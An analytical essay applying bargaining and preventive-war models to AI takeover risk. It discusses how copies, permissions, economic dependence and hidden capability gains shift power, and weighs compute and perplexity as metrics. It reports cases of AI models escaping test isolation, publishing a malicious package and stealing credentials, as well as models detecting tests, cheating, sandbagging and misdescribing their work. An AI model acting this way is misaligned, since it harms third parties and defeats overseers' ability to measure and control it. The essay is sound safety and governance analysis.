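The best argument for a sharp threshold is that some kinds of success make further success easier. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models AI agents that hack into computers and use them to run more agents. If each agent produces on average 0.9 new ones before defenders remove it, a group of 100 shrinks to about 35 after ten rounds. If each produces 1.1, the group grows to about 260 and keeps growing. A small improvement in hacking ability can therefore turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. When agents work together, a large enough initial group can also grow without limit even if no individual agent improves.

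AI systems that speed up AI research could have a similar effect on capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that this feedback could compress years of progress into months or weeks. Fast progress and a steep curve are separate problems, though. A developer could respond to faster progress by training less often if the curve is shallow, but if it is steep, the next model might be too large a step however long the developer waited to train it.

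People who expect a gradual rise can point out that an attacker would have to defeat many different defences, run by different organisations, and that luck would affect the outcome. Both make the curve less steep. If systems of roughly human ability exist for several years before much stronger ones, humans can also use the earlier systems to find software flaws, monitor later systems and strengthen institutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes a model in which AI has usually transformed much of the world before it fully reaches human level. If so, the world would move less abruptly from being unprepared to facing very capable AI.

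This argument depends on defenders using the new systems about as quickly as attackers could. It is also weaker for a developer's own computers, where a stronger model might run for weeks before anyone outside had a comparable system to defend with. The chance of takeover seems more likely to rise sharply at some threshold there, and gradually in society at large.

Uncertainty about where a sharp threshold lies can make it look gradual. Suppose that one of the next ten increases in capability will make a takeover possible, and that each is equally likely to be the one. As estimated today, the chance that a takeover is possible rises by 0.1 with each increase. But the risk from the next increase grows each time one passes without crossing the threshold. The first has a 1-in-10 chance of crossing it, and if the first five don't, the sixth has a 1-in-5 chance. A run of uneventful releases is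 therefore a reason to allow larger steps only if it also provides evidence that the threshold is further away than people thought.

### How to shrink the steps

If the curve is logistic, a developer who knows where the AI side is on it can easily calculate the necessary adjustment. The table divides the range from 0.05 to 0.30 into five equal increases in power and shows how large a gain in capability each allows.

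| AI side's power before | AI side's power after | Permissible gain on the logistic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The last gain in capability is only a third of the first. If the developer also makes each rise in power smaller, for example by letting power rise by a quarter of the remaining room each year, capability growth has to slow even more. Between the first year and the tenth, the yearly rise in power would shrink by a factor of about 13, and the yearly gain in capability by a factor of about 38.

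A developer that doesn't know where the AI side is on the curve should plan for the steepest part. On the logistic scale, a capability gain can raise p by at most about a quarter of the gain's size, so gains of 0.2 keep each rise to 0.05 or less from any starting point. Humans who expect the AI side to take everything that peace saves have a cap of 0.0125, which would require gains of 0.05 or less. If the true curve might be twice as steep, the developer should halve the gains.

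A developer that plans for the worst case gives up capability that was probably safe, since at the start a gain of 0.2 would raise p by only 0.01. It could recover some of that capability if better evidence ruled out the steepest curves. If humans are patient, the total gain still has to stay below 2.1 units, however small the steps.

When p has a true threshold, small steps help only if the developer can learn something between them. Testing the stages of a takeover separately would be more informative than another overall score, because it could show which missing ability is keeping p low. The developer should take smaller steps once that ability starts to improve, even if the overall index is rising no faster than before.

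## Counting copies, access and economic dependence as power

In September 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Less than a day later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), it launched personal agents called Dots, which run on the existing GPT-6 Astra model and each have their own cloud computer. The launch gave AI systems access to many more people's accounts without changing any score on a capability index.

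The AI side's chance of prevailing, p, can also rise when a developer runs more copies of the same model, gives them wider permissions, or puts them in charge of money and infrastructure. A limit on new models would not prevent these increases. If people come to rely on the systems, they may also be unwilling to shut them down even while they still can.

### How much power extra copies add

In the same month, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the proof at the same time and found it 88 hours after the first ones started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), about 13 million per agent. A related problem, about fluids without viscosity, had taken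 nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

This shows that a developer can assemble a hundred times as many cooperating agents within days. It does not isolate what the extra copies add, because OpenAI gave the larger group the earlier result to build on and switched that group to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

The ratio form of the contest function gives a rough estimate of how this could change p. Suppose the AI side's p starts at 0.05 and its resources are proportional to the number of copies. If m is 1, so that doubling the copies doubles the odds, ten times as many copies raise p to 0.34 and a hundred times as many raise it to 0.84. If m is 0.5, the same increases raise p to 0.14 and 0.34. The lower value of m is more realistic if extra copies mostly repeat each other's work. Extra copies may add very little if a takeover depends on a step that none of them can do.

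The total number of copies can be misleading, because thousands of copies answering separate customers are not a coordinated group. A developer could cap the number of agents that can communicate or work towards the same goal, as well as the total. The total still matters because copies of one model share its flaws and might misbehave in the same way without communicating. The cap would also have to cover agents used in the developer's own research, since the Navier–Stokes agents were not a public product.

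Cost currently limits the size of these groups. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars". But cost is an unreliable limit. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. If a developer could run seven times as many equally capable agents on the same budget, p would rise from 0.05 to 0.27 when m is 1.

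A cap on the number of copies doesn't account for their speed, and a faster copy can do more in an hour. It would be better to limit how many tokens a group of cooperating agents can produce each day, and to recalculate the limit for each new model, since a more capable model can do more with the same number of tokens.

### What wider permissions can do

In the earlier example of a takeover with one weak stage, increasing the chance of success at that stage from 6 to 60 percent raised p from 0.05 to above 0.5. If the stage is weak because the AI lacks access, a developer could grant that access by changing a setting or by making a mistake.

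Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

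Claude Mythos 5 did the most worrying things. It tried to set up an email account, but signing up required a phone number and it couldn't find money to buy one. It used a disposable email address instead to open an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It then published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

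These incidents are evidence that a model's access can grow suddenly without any change in its abilities, and that its developer may not notice. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The incidents are only weak evidence about the chance of a successful takeover, since each run involved a single copy and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate, hide evidence or pursue goals beyond the exercise.

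Anthropic believes these incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. But isolation can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A permission limits a system's power only while the system can't get around it, so developers need stronger barriers as models improve.

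A system may also use a service it has permission to use in ways that weren't intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

Mythos 5 had to work to get an email address and failed to get money. Personal agents have easier access to both. OpenAI's Dots agents can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts their users connect. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that the agents will soon have their own email addresses.

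Developers can grant such permissions in stages. An agent might begin by reading information, then prepare actions for a person to approve, and later act alone within a limit. OpenAI already uses some of these stages. When ChatGPT gained access to users' bank accounts in May 2026, it could read balances and transactions but not move money, as Quartz (2026) reported. Subscribers in the United States can approve purchases by Dots through a digital wallet.

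Approval becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of requests grows. Suppose ten million agents each ask for approval ten times a day, and users wrongly approve one request in ten thousand. That would let through 10,000 harmful actions a day. Developers would need to have agents ask for approval only for actions that matter, and block some actions even if the user approves them.

### Money, infrastructure and reliance

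Money is especially useful to an AI system because it can buy more copies of the system and more access. A spending limit that looks small for one agent may be very large in total. If ten million agents could each spend $50 without approval, together they would control $500 million. A developer therefore needs to limit total spending as well as spending by each agent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision and restricting their ownership of assets. Ownership matters because disconnecting a user's account cuts off an agent's access to the user's money, but not to money the agent owns.

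A developer can stop an agent that runs on the developer's own cloud computers. Stopping it may be much harder if the agent can rent servers elsewhere or manages the data centre it runs on. Developers could keep agents on machines that humans can turn off without the agents' help, and deny the agents control over electricity supplies, backups and their own permissions.

Human reliance is harder to cap because it depends on what users do. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) indicates the scale. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use the system more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Most could probably manage without a chatbot, but an agent that handles what OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* calls "ongoing responsibilities" would be harder to give up, particularly for companies. These agents,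 called Dots, are now on by default in the Enterprise plan.

A staged release gives a developer time to see what people start to depend on. OpenAI offered Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month in September and to those paying $20 in December. But Forlini's report suggests OpenAI staged the release to improve the product and because the agents needed so much computing power. A release that is gradual for these reasons will speed up as soon as the product gets cheaper. To limit reliance, the developer would have to tie each expansion to evidence that users could still cope without the agents.

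One way to get this evidence is to turn agents off for short periods, in a few places at a time, and see what stops working. Hospitals test their backup generators for similar reasons. Customers could also keep records in formats that other software can read and retain enough trained staff to do essential work by hand. These precautions cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until someone needs them, so companies under competitive pressure may drop them.

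### How humans could lose influence without a conflict

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose most of their influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Workers earn about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who obey orders.

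If AI systems can do people's work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. As governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of workers, they have less reason to listen to workers, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics, for instance, and governments can use AI systems to predict and prevent protests.

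The result might be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than today but control little of what happens. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

Here humans hand over influence without anyone demanding it, because each decision benefits whoever makes it. In salami tactics, by contrast, one side keeps asking for a little more. A limit on p might not prevent the handover, because humans could still be likely to win an open conflict while no government or company was willing to start one.

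*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in power. It argues that people will still own capital even if wages disappear. Owners will receive all the income from AI systems that aren't paid wages, and competition between copies may push any wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income heavily. The essay estimates that a loss of power by all humans, despite technically aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

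The argument about capital is persuasive about income, but owning something doesn't always give people control over it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Taxes and benefits would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

Concentrated human power would also be a problem for a bargain with AI systems. The few people able to order a shutdown would probably be the ones profiting most from the systems, and they might accept a loss of security that falls mainly on everyone else.

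Another objection in the essay is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better as it develops and can use AI systems to help. This is a good reason not to design every safeguard today. But humans who wait may find that resisting would leave them worse off than giving in. In the example with twelve monthly gains, their best choice after the seventh was to accept the rest.

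In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would be so passive, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the process, such as political movements and organised resistance. Societies also react to what they expect, so the prospect of very powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict.

If Jedlička is right, a preventive conflict is more likely and a quiet loss of influence less so. A developer that expands deployment quickly might therefore provoke resistance well before its systems are strong enough to threaten anyone.

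### How integration changes the bargain

Integrating AI systems into the economy has two opposite effects on the bargain. It raises p by giving the systems more access and resources. It also raises d, the share of value a conflict would destroy, because shutting down the systems would interrupt work that people rely on.

In the running example, suppose the AI side's power would settle at 0.25 without integration. This is below the ceiling of 0.30 for patient parties, so a bargain can hold. Integration raises the final power to 0.35 and the cost of conflict, d, from 0.2 to 0.3. A final power of 0.35 would exceed the old ceiling, but the higher d raises the ceiling to 0.05 + 0.3/0.7, or about 0.48.

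| | Without integration | With integration |
|---|---|---|
| AI side's final power | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Share of value that conflict destroys | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling for patient parties | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Humans' yearly share if they keep all the savings | 0.80 | 0.755 |
| Humans' yearly share if the AI side takes all the savings | 0.60 | 0.455 |

The bargain can still hold, but humans get worse terms. The economy would have to be about 6 percent larger to make up for their smaller share if humans keep the savings from avoiding conflict, and about 32 percent larger if the AI side takes those savings. Integration could plausibly bring gains of that size, so humans might reasonably choose it.

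The higher ceiling depends on how the two sides divide those savings. If they split them equally, the ceiling rises only from 0.18 to 0.26, and neither plan would be safe for patient humans.

The ceiling also depends on when d, the share of value a conflict would destroy, rises. The figure of 0.48 assumes that d is 0.3 whenever the conflict takes place. But if humans can act before integration begins, a conflict would destroy only 0.2, and they could secure 0.76 of each year's value. Once integration begins, they could keep at most 0.755. Patient humans would therefore do slightly better by fighting before integration, which lowers the ceiling to about 0.34. Humans with a discount factor of 0.96 would accept integration, though only narrowly if it took a single year.

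If people become dependent on AI systems while the systems are still weak, the ceiling does rise to 0.48, but only because humans have less to gain from fighting. They could now secure 0.665 of each year's value by conflict, down from 0.76. A developer that recalculated its limit each time d rose could get permission for more powerful systems by making its customers more dependent. To avoid this, an assessor should keep using the value of d from before integration, even if this rules out some growth that a bargain could survive.

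### When dependence keeps the peace

Whether economic dependence helps humans is largely a matter of which side a break would hurt. A single value of d doesn't show this, so suppose instead that the winner of a conflict receives everything undamaged and each side bears its own losses from the conflict. If the AI side's power is 0.25 and each side would lose 0.1 of each year's value in a conflict, humans can expect between 0.65 and 0.85 of that value from a peaceful deal.

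If integration adds 0.1 to the humans' costs, the range becomes 0.55 to 0.85, so the worst deal they would accept gets worse. If it adds 0.1 to the AI side's costs instead, the range becomes 0.65 to 0.95, which improves the best deal humans could hope for. Humans should strongly prefer the second change, but a test of whether peace is possible would give the same result for both, because each raises the ceiling on the AI side's power by 0.1.

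This is another reason to make AI systems depend on supplies that humans control, if the systems care about continuing to run. Human dependence on AI systems gives the systems a much weaker reason to keep the peace, especially if they have little use for the human economy. The balance could also change over time. If AI systems learn to run power stations while people forget how to manage without AI, a break between them will hurt humans more and AI systems less.

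Human dependence on AI systems also weakens the threat of shutdown. Suppose the agreement gives humans 0.70 of each year's value. Without integration, they could get 0.60 by fighting, so the AI side could take up to 0.10 more than agreed before humans would do better to fight. With integration, they could get only 0.455 by fighting, so the AI side could take up to 0.245 more. Humans could still shut the systems down, but doing so would hurt them more than any breach smaller than that.

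Smaller penalties can restore some of this protection. Suppose the AI side takes an extra 0.05 a year, and humans can withdraw a set of permissions until it stops, though they lose 0.02 a year themselves while doing so. They would have good reason to withdraw the permissions, whereas a complete shutdown would be out of proportion. Such penalties require a developer to build systems that it can turn off one function, customer or region at a time without making the other parts fail.

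Whoever decides whether to carry out the threat must also be willing to accept the resulting losses. A company that earns most of its revenue from AI agents may hesitate to suspend them even when the public would benefit. A government could make suspension more likely by arranging in advance to compensate customers, or by giving the decision to an official who doesn't depend on the company's profits. Without such arrangements, AI systems might reasonably expect humans to overlook many small breaches.

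## Detecting power gains that are hard to observe

Humans can respond to a breach of an agreement only if they notice it. The calculations so far assume that both sides know how powerful the AI side is and how much stronger it will soon become. But a developer can train a more capable model without announcing it, and an AI system might perform below its ability on a test. Debs and Monteiro modelled states that arm in secret and found that the resulting uncertainty can lead to attacks on states that have not armed.

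### A model of secret investment

In the model, one state, the target, can invest in more military power, but the new power takes time to arrive. Meanwhile, a rival looks for evidence of the investment and then either attacks or offers a settlement. If the target has invested, the rival finds clear evidence with probability s and otherwise sees only an ambiguous signal. If the target hasn't invested, the rival always sees the ambiguous signal. An attack settles the dispute before the new power is ready.

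Suppose the investment would shift 0.4 of the value at stake from the rival to the target, a preventive war would destroy 0.2, and the target would have to spend 0.05 to invest. (In the running example, patient humans would lose 0.4 of each year's value if the AI side's power rose by 0.5.) The rival makes the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. It therefore loses the full 0.2 if it attacks, while a target that hasn't invested gets the same from war as from peace.

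If the rival always finds the evidence, it will attack any target that invests, because it loses 0.2 by fighting and 0.4 by accepting the shift. The target foresees this and doesn't invest. The threat also deters investments that would cause a larger shift, since the rival would have even more reason to attack. If the investment would shift only 0.15, the rival would lose less by accepting it than by fighting, so the target could invest openly. Full transparency therefore brings peace whatever the size of the possible shift.

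Detection doesn't have to be perfect. Even if the rival never attacks without clear evidence, the target gains 0.4 only when its investment goes unnoticed, so on average it can expect (1 − s) × 0.4. If s is at least 0.875, this is no more than the 0.05 that the investment costs. In general, if E is the effect of the investment and k is its cost, the target has no reason to invest when

s ≥ 1 − k/E.

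If s is only 0.5 and the rival always waits for clear evidence, the target would invest, because it could expect to gain 0.2 from investing 0.05. But if the rival were sure the target would invest, it would attack on any signal, and the target would then do better not to invest. So neither side can act predictably, and each has to randomize with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

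An attack lowers the rival's payoff by 0.2 but prevents a loss of 0.4 if the target has invested, so the rival is indifferent about attacking when an ambiguous signal means a 50 percent chance of investment. Since half of all investments produce clear evidence, this happens when the target invests with probability 0.67. The target is indifferent about investing when its expected gain equals the 0.05 it puts in. It escapes detection half the time, so it must then escape attack a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05). The rival therefore attacks after 75 percent of ambiguous signals, and half of those attacks hit a target that has not invested.

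If c is the cost of a preventive war, the general formulas are

chance that the target invests = c/[c + (1 − s)(E − c)]

chance that the rival attacks after an ambiguous signal = 1 − k/[(1 − s)E].

| Chance of detecting an investment | Target invests | Rival attacks after an ambiguous signal | Overall chance of an attack | Chance of an attack on a target that hasn't invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
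| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 0.875 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As s rises from 0 to 0.8, attacks on targets that haven't invested become much rarer, but the overall chance of an attack hardly falls. The target invests more often because the rival is less willing to attack on ambiguous evidence. The sudden drop to zero depends on both sides knowing s and all the costs exactly, so a real change would be less abrupt. Still, a monitoring system that catches most secret gains might prevent much less conflict than its success rate suggests.

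Mistaken attacks are more common when war is less destructive. If an attack destroyed only 0.05 instead of 0.2, the rival would be willing to attack on a one-in-eight suspicion, and seven-eighths of its attacks after ambiguous signals would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro use this to explain why powerful states sometimes attack weak ones on thin evidence. Their example is Iraq, which the United States and its allies invaded in 2003 on the suspicion that it had secret weapons programmes. Later searches found no stockpiles of such weapons. The case fits the model well, but it is only one case, and historians can point to other motives for the war.

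Shutting down a fairly weak AI system might also destroy little, so developers who followed this logic would often shut down systems that had hidden nothing. These mistaken shutdowns would be far less terrible than a mistaken war, but a system that expects to be shut down whether or not it cooperates has little reason to cooperate.

### Whether war requires hidden information

In an early summary of the paper, Monteiro wrote that the argument "restricts the role of commitment problems" as a cause of war. Economic growth rarely shifts power both far and fast, and a threat of attack can deter a large, visible investment. On this view, preventive wars happen mainly because states can't see what their rivals are doing.

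Krainin replies that slow gains can also rule out every bargain, even if both sides know about each gain in advance. In the running example, a threat of attack would not deter a yearly gain of 0.05, because each gain is too small to fight over. And if the gains come from general economic growth, there may be no one who can stop them.

The two results are compatible, since they describe different ways of gaining power. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result requires an actor who can choose not to invest and who would suffer from the attack. AI development only partly meets these conditions. A developer can cancel a training run, but if humans responded to a dangerous increase by fighting the AI systems, the developer would suffer only a small part of the harm. Several competing developers might also produce a steady rise in power that none of them could stop alone. Good monitoring would remove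 one cause of conflict between humans and AI systems, but the cumulative condition would still apply.

Humans are uncertain about what AI systems want, as well as how strong they are. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. If the declining state responds with limited containment, a hostile rising state has less to gain from pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, which can avert a preventive war even when the power shift is large. This is an argument for developers to keep some restrictions on a well-behaved AI system, because a hostile system would have a strong reason to fake good behaviour if that immediately earned it full access.

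### Who hides what from whom

A laboratory with an unreleased AI model is the closest match for the target in Debs and Monteiro's theoretical model. The laboratory decides to train the AI model, training takes months, and outsiders see only indirect evidence. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in December, describes three such AI models. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an internal model from September scored 181.8. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, scored 179.4 when it came out in November, and by then Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3.

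Someone who judged Anthropic only by its products would therefore have noticed this level of capability about two months late. The delay matters because an internal model can already be running on the developer's own computers, where the chance of a takeover is most likely to rise sharply.

Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but so far developers have controlled what reviewers see and publish. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions another METR study, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI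 progress at Anthropic. The public version of that study was heavily redacted. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which should make power gains much easier to detect.

An AI system that deliberately underperforms on tests is a looser match, because its developer made the investment and the system only conceals the result. The developer can also examine the system far more closely than any state can examine a rival, by running the same test thousands of times, looking at its internal workings and retraining it. But the system gives up almost nothing by answering wrongly. If it gave up 0.005 instead of 0.05 by hiding a gain, the chance of detection would have to be at least 0.9875 to make concealment pointless.

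Some power gains go unnoticed even though no one is hiding them. A new training method may make models more capable in ways that its inventors haven't measured, or users may find a way of combining existing models that works much better than expected. Only better measurement helps in these cases, because there is no concealment for threats to deter, and even a completely honest developer can't disclose gains it doesn't know about.

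### Models that recognise tests

A system can underperform selectively only if it can tell a test from real work, and recent models often can. OpenAI has said this about its own newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Anthropic has measured how often this recognition affects what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores how strongly signs of test awareness connect to the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold for test awareness influencing a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little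 about how the choices changed. Test results are misleading if the model becomes more careful during the test, but not if it merely remarks on the test and carries on.

The LessWrong user peralice tested directly whether a model behaves differently when told it is in a benchmark (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Given a task with an obvious way to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

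An assessor who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line in place would underestimate its cheating on this task by a factor of about five. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single artificial environment, so the effect could be quite different in size elsewhere. In related tests, peralice also found that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that didn't match its code. These descriptions were convincing enough that, at first, the automatic grader seemed to have flagged the solutions as cheating by mistake.

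These results are about conduct, and a model that cheats less when it knows about a test isn't necessarily concealing any skill. But the same sensitivity to testing would let a model hide a skill if it had a motive to, and a cap on capability could create that motive. If a low score leads to wider access or a larger next training run, a system that wants either benefits from scoring low. The developer may benefit from the low score too, which would give it little reason to look for the hidden ability.

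An assessor can search for hidden skills by briefly training a copy of the model on correct answers. A skill the model already has should appear sooner than one it has to learn. The assessor can also repeat a test in different forms while a gain is developing. If each of three tests had an independent 0.5 chance of exposing the gain, together they would have the 0.875 chance needed for peace in the example. But a model that recognises one test may recognise all three, in which case repeating the test adds almost nothing.

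Even honest models are becoming harder to assess. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR rates models by how long people take to do the hardest tasks the models can complete, a length that originally doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America. METR has since had to add much longer tasks and open-ended ones that can't be graded automatically. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

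### Training compute

Developers and regulators could avoid some of these problems by measuring what goes into a model instead of what it does. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and the model can't misreport it. Large training runs also need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

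This measure can miss power gains because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. Compute still matters for research as a whole because developers need it to run experiments and generate training data.

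Because the disclosure says "most", it is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, as one commenter observed in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure does include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. As backslashN argues, the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

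Anthropic now recommends a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, but a lower threshold would go out of date in the same way. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every six months, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset about 20 months of these gains. A compute threshold is useful for deciding which developers to examine, but it is a poor measure of how much power they have added.

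### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different metric, perplexity, partly as a basis for agreed limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large collection of documents.

The model assigns a probability, P, to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −log P over many tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a token with a probability of one half takes one bit to store and one with a probability of a quarter takes two.

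This metric has several advantages over a set of tests. A single number reflects a wide range of abilities, and it keeps improving after most benchmarks have become too easy. It might also give early warning of skills that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model is less likely to be pursuing its own goals and so less likely to underperform on purpose.

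OpenAI published loss measurements for 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. But the capabilities of the finished models did not accelerate nearly as much.

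It isn't clear which measure is the better guide. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent acceleration is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One possible reason is that newer models train more heavily on code. Vladimir Ivanov separately analysed openly available models and found that testing on code and on ordinary web text led to much the same conclusions. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

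### What perplexity misses

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows figures for four OpenAI models, using OpenAI's loss measurements and Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
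| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the much more capable model. Similarly, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated the size of this blind spot in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Ivanov doubts that this figure would apply exactly to the leading laboratories. If perplexity were capped, they would put more effort into other ways of improving their models, so the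 blind spot could grow.

Gains of this size could use up the room for a bargain, and an assessor who tracked only perplexity would not detect them. Suppose again that 14 points are worth 1.5 units on the logistic scale. With perplexity held constant, a gain of 6.9 points a year would raise the AI side's power from 0.05 to about 0.10 in the first year, and past the ceiling of 0.30 in just under three years.

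Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse than it needs to be. For example, they could change how training winds down, or train the model on a task slightly different from next-token prediction. A later stage of training could then recover the lost ability. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look weak on a capability index would cost more, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

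*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this at once, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in method. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and to retrain models to reveal abilities that a company had obscured. They expect people to notice the worst abuses, and still favour a limit on perplexity as one of several measures.

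Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. The company gave four models similar training after pretraining, then audited them for misaligned behaviour. The audit scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

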